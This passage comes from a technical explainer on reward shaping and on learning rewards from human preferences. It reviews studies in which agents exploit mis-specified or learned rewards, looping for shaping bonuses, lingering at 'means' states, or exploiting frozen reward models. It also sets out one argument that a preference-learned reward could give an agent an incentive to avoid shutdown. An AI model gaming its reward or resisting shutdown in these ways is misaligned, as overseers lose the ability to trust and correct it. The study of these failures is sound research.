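*Goal-Space Planning* also argues that shaping will do little for REINFORCE and PPO, two widely used learning methods, because they evaluate an action by the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow it. In that sum, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s) whichever action is taken, so the immediate feedback that helped the learners on the grid disappears.

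But subtracting the same number from every return can still help. In the chain, going forward from the third state returns 98, and stepping back before heading for the goal returns about 94. The simplest form of REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed, so it encourages both. With the chain's true values as potentials, shaping changes these returns to 0 and about −4, so REINFORCE discourages only the step back. Many versions of REINFORCE already subtract an estimate of the state's value, though, and gain little from a potential that does the same.

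PPO usually collects a limited number of steps and estimates the rest of the return, so it can learn from some shaping rewards before later ones cancel them.

The evidence on PPO is mixed. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trained a PPO agent on Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The agent lost 1 at every step until it reached the goal or 200 steps had passed. When they also rewarded it for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. When they used the same distance as a potential, the agent no longer had a reason to avoid the goal, but it learned no faster than without shaping.

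This fits the argument about cancellation, but Lidayan and colleagues suggest another explanation. The car has to roll back down to gain speed, and each time it loses the extra reward it has just earned. In another experiment with PPO, described below, rewards that cancelled over each episode did speed up learning. The argument therefore seems right for methods that use complete returns, but too strong for PPO as people normally use it.

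### Turning advice into a potential

People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to give every state a number. A driving instructor might want to reward a learner for braking before a bend without working out how promising each position on the road is. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into a potential. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that it could change the best policy. (Harutyunyan is one of the authors of the correction.)

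In the 2015 method, the potential depends on both the state and the action, and the agent learns it alongside the task. The potential estimates the negative of the total advice reward still to come. Once the agent has learned it, the difference between successive potentials equals the advice reward. This should be a warning sign, because the agent then receives the full advice reward at every step, just as it would if the advice had not been converted into a potential.

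A potential that depends on the action lowers the returns of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues thought it was enough to add back the initial potential, which they set to 0, so in practice the agent added nothing. Behboudian and colleagues proved that the agent has to add back the current potential. The original derivation was correct only for the first action.

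They tested this on a two-by-two grid where reaching the goal gave 1, gamma was 0.3 and a bad adviser gave 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent next to the goal could repeatedly step away and come back, collecting 1 every second step. This loop is worth at least 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, compared with 1 for going to the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method failed to settle on the shortest route, even with much more exploration, while agents using the corrected method found it.

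However, when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, agents using the corrected method learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Suppose an agent takes an advised action for the first time, when all its potentials are 0. The extra reward comes from the old potentials, so it is 0. The agent then learns from the advice and lowers that action's potential to, say, −0.5. When it next compares actions, it adds the −0.5 back to that action's value, so the action its adviser recommended looks worse than the others.

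Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent estimates the value of following the advice separately and adds it to its ordinary estimates only when choosing an action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the agent uses only its ordinary estimates. Agents using PIES learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice.

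But the researchers chose how quickly the weight fell based on how good the advice was. In the small grid, it reached 0 after about 5 episodes with the bad adviser and 50 with the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the rate this way.

### Curiosity rewards that the agent gives back

A curiosity reward, such as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, depends on what the agent has already seen, so it isn't a function of the current state alone. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues convert such rewards to a potential-based form with a method they call potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual, then loses them all at the last step of the episode, with an adjustment for discounting. If it earns bonuses of 1 and 0.5 in the first two steps of a three-step episode and gamma is 0.99, it loses 1/0.99² + 0.5/0.99, or about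 1.53, at the third step. The loss equals the total of the bonuses when both are discounted to the start of the episode.

At any point in the episode, the bonuses the agent has already earned fix a part of the final loss that its next action can't change. Any later bonuses will cancel. The bonuses therefore give the agent no reason to prefer one action to another, provided that no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. Most curiosity rewards meet this condition, but "empowerment", which rewards an agent for being where its future actions can have many different effects, does not.

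A large penalty at the end of an episode can teach an agent early in training that the states it reaches late are bad, although these are often the states it most needs to explore. A second version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so both the ordinary rewards and the final penalty average about 0.

Forbes and colleagues tested both versions with PPO on a small grid where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gave 1. Its bonus for visiting a square shrank with each visit. In the first setting, the bonus was small enough that it rarely changed the best policy. In the second, the bonus was five times as large, gamma was 0.995 instead of 0.99, and the best policy changed often. The table shows how many steps of training the agents needed and how long their episodes were afterwards:

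| Bonus | Training, small bonus | Episode length | Training, large bonus | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never learned | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million | 37.1 | never learned | 634.7 |
| PBIM with the average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

With the large bonus, agents using the second version of PBIM learned almost five times as fast as those with the ordinary bonus and finished in fewer steps. Agents using the first version almost never reached the goal within the limit of 640 steps, although both versions have the same guarantee.

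PBIM did less well with the small bonus. Agents with the ordinary bonus learned fastest, and those with no bonus ended up with the shortest routes. Forbes and colleagues suggest that an agent explores under PBIM partly because it is slow to learn about the loss at the end. In an easy task, it may learn this and stop exploring before it has solved the task. PBIM's benefit therefore comes before the agent has learned about the loss, while the guarantee applies to an agent that has finished learning.

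In a longer paper, Forbes and colleagues show that PBIM is a special case of a method that covers every potential-based reward. Some other versions of that method did better than PBIM in their tests.

### Potentials that depend on everything the agent has seen

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back curiosity rewards at the end of each episode, because what an agent learned in one episode can still be useful in the next. They let the potential depend on the agent's history across all its episodes, so that the potential can measure how much the agent has learned.

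They first consider a designer who compares learning algorithms by the reward each one earns while learning. They prove that, in this case, a bonus derived from any potential based on the history leaves the best algorithm unchanged, and that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to do so.

In one test, an algorithm had ten pulls on two levers, one paying out with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. The potential was the number of times the algorithm had pulled whichever lever paid out first. Shaping with this potential helped the training system find a good strategy sooner. Using the same number directly as a reward produced algorithms that stuck with the first lever to pay out, even when it was the worse one. If an algorithm pulls at random until its first win, that win comes from the worse lever one time in ten.

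Most designers care more about the policy an agent has at the end of training. Within a single episode, the final potential again remains in the total reward and can favour the wrong policy. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the wrong policy's advantage eventually shrinks towards zero if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. For example, a potential that starts at 0 and can't go above 100 can rise by a whole point at most 100 times.

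One experiment used 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, of 10 per pull. The discount factor, gamma, was 0.9, and the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. After the agent has tried 50, pulling a new lever brings an extra reward of 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1, while repeating an old one brings 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5, so the extra reward favors a new lever by 0.9. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull brings an extra reward of −10, which no longer affects its choice. Agents with this potential tried more levers than agents with no bonus, and still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. Agents with an ordinary bonus for varying their actions kept switching away from it.

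The theorem doesn't limit how long "eventually" can be, since an agent may still be making discoveries late in training. But this kind of potential can help where an ordinary one doesn't. In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues replaced the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley with a smoothed version of the greatest distance it had reached so far in training. The agent then learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping, probably in part because it no longer lost reward each time the car rolled back to gain speed.

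## Whether rewards learned from people can keep means and ends apart

All four views about the key assume that someone knows how much of its score comes from the value of the room behind the door. When an agent learns its rewards from people's choices, nobody supplies that information. People only say which of two options they prefer, and someone who wants to open the door will prefer having the key to not having it.

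### Two ways to read a choice

A common way to learn rewards from people is to show them pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which clip they prefer. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains their answers. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, trace the standard version to work that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. It assumes that people compare the total reward the agent receives during each clip. If those totals are R₁ and R₂, the chance that a person picks the first clip is

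σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns a difference into a probability. Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

But a clip usually stops before its consequences do. Someone comparing two stretches of a chess game will care about who looks likely to win from the final position. Marklund and Van Roy therefore add V₁ and V₂, the values that the person attaches to the states in which the clips end:

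σ((R₁ + V₁) − (R₂ + V₂))

They call R + V the bootstrapped return. To see the difference, suppose that in one clip the agent picks up the key to the room that holds a reward of 10. In the other, it picks up a coin that the person values at 8 for its own sake, and no more reward follows.

| What people compare | Key clip | Coin clip | Chance of choosing the key clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 0 | 8 | 0.03% |
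| Reward received plus value of the last state | 0 + 10 | 8 + 0 | 88% |

If people choose the key clip 88 per cent of the time, the second model can explain their choices with the true rewards. The standard model can explain them only by giving the key a reward of 10, which is 2 more than the coin's. The designer at the fork added the same 10 by hand, but here it comes from fitting the standard model to people's choices.

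### When the learned reward is the value

Marklund and colleagues work out what the standard method learns from people who choose by the second model. Their Theorem 2 assumes that both clips in a pair start in the same state and show one move each, that the comparisons connect all the states (directly or through other states), and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Under these assumptions, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is the highest possible degree of conflation.

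Marklund and colleagues prove this by noting that the reward for the shared starting state cancels. The person's choice therefore depends only on the difference in value between the two states where the clips end. The standard method doesn't represent value separately from reward, so it gives those two states rewards that differ by the same amount.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state circuit, where the agent can wait at the means, losing 1 per step, or go on to an end worth M. Suppose the person values every state correctly and the conditions of Theorem 2 hold. Then any policy that is best by the learned reward has a true average of −1, the worst possible, provided that

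M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

Here ε is again the chance of leaving the common state at each step. If ε is 0.01, M only has to be above about 1.01. Going round is worthwhile only if M is above 1, so the theorem covers nearly every case where it is.

With M at 20, the learned rewards are 0 in the common state, 18.6 at the means and 19.8 at the end. Staying at the means earns 18.6 per step, and going round earns (18.6 + 19.8)/102, or about 0.4. Making the end easier to reach doesn't solve the problem. With ε at 0.5, a mistaken reward of 1 at the means did no harm, but the learned rewards are 9.5 at the means and 15.25 at the end, so staying earns 9.5 per step and going round earns about 6.2.

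If the means is worth 18.6 more than the common state, a person would choose the common state about once in 120 million comparisons. Real datasets have a limited number of comparisons, so they could show only that the means is much better. The exact figure hardly matters, though, because a learned reward of 5 would also keep the agent at the means.

The length of the clips matters more, because longer clips show more of the reward and leave less for the person to anticipate. In a clip of one move, the person scores waiting at the means as −1 + 18.6 = 17.6 and waiting in the common state as 0. In a clip of 25 moves, waiting at the means scores −25 + 18.6 = −6.4, so the person prefers the common state. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value that still leads to severe misalignment, but Theorem 3 covers only single moves. The result would depend on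 which clips people saw, since they would still add the 18.6 to a long clip that only ends at the means.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine a person whose end goal is for an agent to shut down. That person would prefer clips in which the agent takes steps towards shutting down, so a reward learned from those preferences would reward the steps. The agent could keep collecting that reward only by staying on. This is an argument about incentives, and they report no experiment in which an agent stayed on for this reason.

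### Learned rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. In the main experiments, each agent first imitated an expert and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips, each 25 moves (about 1.7 seconds) long. A neural network used the standard choice model to turn these comparisons into rewards. A program made the comparisons using the game's real rewards in most runs, and paid contractors made them in the others.

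The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they seem to have looked ahead anyway. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

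The contractors' comparisons produced clearly worse play than the program's in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better play only in Beamrider. Looking ahead explains only part of this. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human labels were mistakes, which were especially harmful in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also penalised deaths in that game, which the score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

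Marklund and colleagues draw their main real example from a video that accompanies the same experiments. In it, the learned reward is high as the agent climbs a ladder toward the key in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent then stays on the top rung indefinitely, much as the agent in the three-state circuit stays at the means.

The ladder is weaker evidence of human anticipation than it looks. The video appears to come from a test in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. They took the model from the best of several runs, but they don't seem to have had several runs with human comparisons to choose from. If so, the comparisons came from the program, which ranked clips only by the reward within each one.

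Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing instead. A comparison shows which clip earned more reward, but not which of its 25 moves earned it. If the clips in which the agent gets the key usually also show it at the top of the ladder, the network can easily assign some of the key's reward to being there. A means can therefore acquire a reward of its own even when nobody judging the clips looks ahead to what it leads to.

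Agents trained on frozen reward models did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye than agents whose reward model kept learning from new comparisons. The frozen model's predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. With new comparisons, the judge could mark down an exploit once it appeared in the clips.

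That remedy works if the judge rates the exploit poorly. The program did, because waiting on a ladder scores no points. A person who judges clips partly by where the agent ends up might prefer an agent waiting at the top of the ladder to one wandering at the bottom, and new comparisons would then reinforce the mistake.

### Comments on actions

People also teach by responding to actions as they happen. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two accounts of how teachers expect a learner to use this feedback. In the first, teachers expect the learner to collect as much reward as possible. In the second, they expect it to treat each response as a comment on what it just did. People trained a virtual animal, responding to isolated actions in one experiment and to an animal that learned over time in another. Both experiments supported the second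 account. The later *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, examines the same contrast.

Suppose a teacher gives 1 for each step along the right path and −0.5 for a step back, because a mild correction seems enough. These scores are clear as comments on each step, but a learner that adds them up gains 0.5 every time it steps forward and back. According to Marklund and colleagues, the 2015 paper showed that an agent that treats this kind of feedback as reward can have an incentive to remain in states with no true reward.

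Comments on actions would be safe to add up if the best available action always got 0 and every other action got minus the amount it loses. This number is the action's optimal advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

As before, Q(s, a) assumes that the agent acts optimally after action a. At the fork, going left has an advantage of 12 − 12 = 0, and going right has an advantage of 10 − 12 = −2. An agent rewarded with advantages can't get a total reward above 0, and it gets 0 only by acting optimally throughout.

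In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove that using exact advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They point out that this amounts to potential-based shaping with the true values as potentials, whereas the learner in Theorem 2 rewards the agent for the level of a state's value.

The difference depends partly on the reward function's inputs. The learner in Theorem 2 assigns rewards to states, so arriving at the means and staying there earn the same 18.6. A learner that assigns rewards to actions can reward them differently. With exact advantages, moving towards the means earns 0 and staying there loses about 1.2. The network that Ibarz and colleagues used took recent screens as input but not the agent's actions, because adding the actions hadn't improved performance.

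### When the learned advantage is only approximate

The standard method learns advantages if people prefer the clip in which the agent's decisions fall less far short of the best ones. Knox and colleagues illustrate this preference with two two-step clips in which every step has a reward of −1. In one clip the agent acts optimally, and in the other its moves leave it 4 worse off than it could have been. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each equally often, although most people would surely prefer the first. They cite their earlier work, in which a model based on how far decisions fall short of the best ones fitted human preferences better than one based on total reward.

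A learned advantage will contain errors, and comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal an error that shifts every action's score by the same amount. If the program adds 0.1 to every score, both clips in a pair gain the same amount and its predictions don't change. But an agent that adds up the scores may now gain by looping forever instead of finishing. If the program subtracts 0.1 instead, every loop lowers the agent's total, and the agent has a reason to end the task as soon as it can, even by failing.

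Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters on 90 small grids. A program generated all the preferences from true advantages. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the choices were noisy, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run, two agents used the same learned numbers. One treated them as rewards and maximised their sum, while the other took the action with the highest number in its current state.

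The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the difference matched what Knox and colleagues had predicted from whether the best loop had a total above or below 0 and whether the task called for the agent to finish or to keep going. In the remaining two, both agents were close to optimal.

When they shifted the numbers so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0, the difference disappeared on all 90 grids. They don't recommend this in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had judged the clips by total reward. Instead, they suggest including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. This gives the program a fixed reference for 0. On 30 grids, it brought the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

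Marklund and colleagues say these results show that an agent does poorly when the learned advantages are only approximate. Knox and colleagues call the mistake "not particularly harmful" if the designer deals with the shifted zero. Agents even learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true rewards. The counts support the milder description for these grids, but the preferences came from a program that followed the assumed model, so the test can't show what the standard method learns from people.

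Knox and colleagues also use advantages to explain why the standard method worked well for language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. In the training they describe, the model gets a learned score for each reply, and nobody adds up the scores over a conversation. Picking the reply with the highest score is correct if the scores are advantages, but if they are rewards, it ignores everything that happens after the reply.

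It also prevents double counting between replies. Suppose a clarifying question scores 2 because it leads to a good answer, and the answer itself scores 3. A model that picks the highest-scoring single reply will answer. If its trainers instead rewarded the total score over a conversation, it could ask ten questions first and collect 20 more points.

### Learning what people anticipate

Marklund and Van Roy propose a more direct fix. The program fits the second choice model by estimating a reward and a value for each state at the same time. It then discards the values, and the agent learns from the rewards alone.

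The program can separate the two because a state counts differently depending on where it appears in a clip. A state the agent passes through contributes its reward to the person's judgement, while the state where the clip ends contributes its value. When two clips end in the same state, the values cancel, and the person's choice depends only on the rewards along the way. For example, Alice's assistant could offer her two meals that would leave her equally healthy. Her choice would then show which one she enjoys more.

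The person's expectations don't have to be correct. Marklund and Van Roy imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so this person likes clips that end at the left edge. A program that assumes the person's beliefs are correct may conclude that moving left there is rewarding in itself. Their method includes the mistaken hope in the value of the left edge without changing its reward.

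They prove that this works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents what the person wants from an endless future. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must imagine every future by the same rules, under which the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state doesn't depend on where the clip ended. Taken literally, this excludes people who think a clip can permanently determine the outcome. Given both assumptions, some pair of reward and value functions reproduces all the person's preferences between clips, and in any such pair the reward function correctly represents what the person wants.

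Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through a wall. The method recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error (the root mean square) down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 600 comparisons per square, and the total is more than twice what Ibarz and colleagues used for a whole Atari game.

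Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the simulated person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because those values then had more influence on each choice. Comparing only clips that ended in the same state sped up learning, most when the values were large.

The method also works if people ignore the future, because the program can then set every value to 0. It can fail if they judge how good each action was and have mistaken beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left will approve of moving left, and the program will record this approval as a reward for moving into a wall. The experiments with the virtual animal suggest that people judge actions this way, at least when they respond to one action at a time. Tests with simulated people can't show whether real people also do this when comparing clips, which matters a great deal for this repair.

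Marklund and Van Roy also note that a person may not see everything relevant in a clip, and that watching it may change what they believe about the environment. Marklund and colleagues add that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult. In the three-state circuit with M at 20 and ε at 0.01, where the true rewards run from −1 to 20, overestimating the reward at the means by only 1.2, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to keep the agent there. A typical error of 0.1 on that scale could therefore keep the agent there too, so a designer would need more comparisons for any state where the agent could linger.
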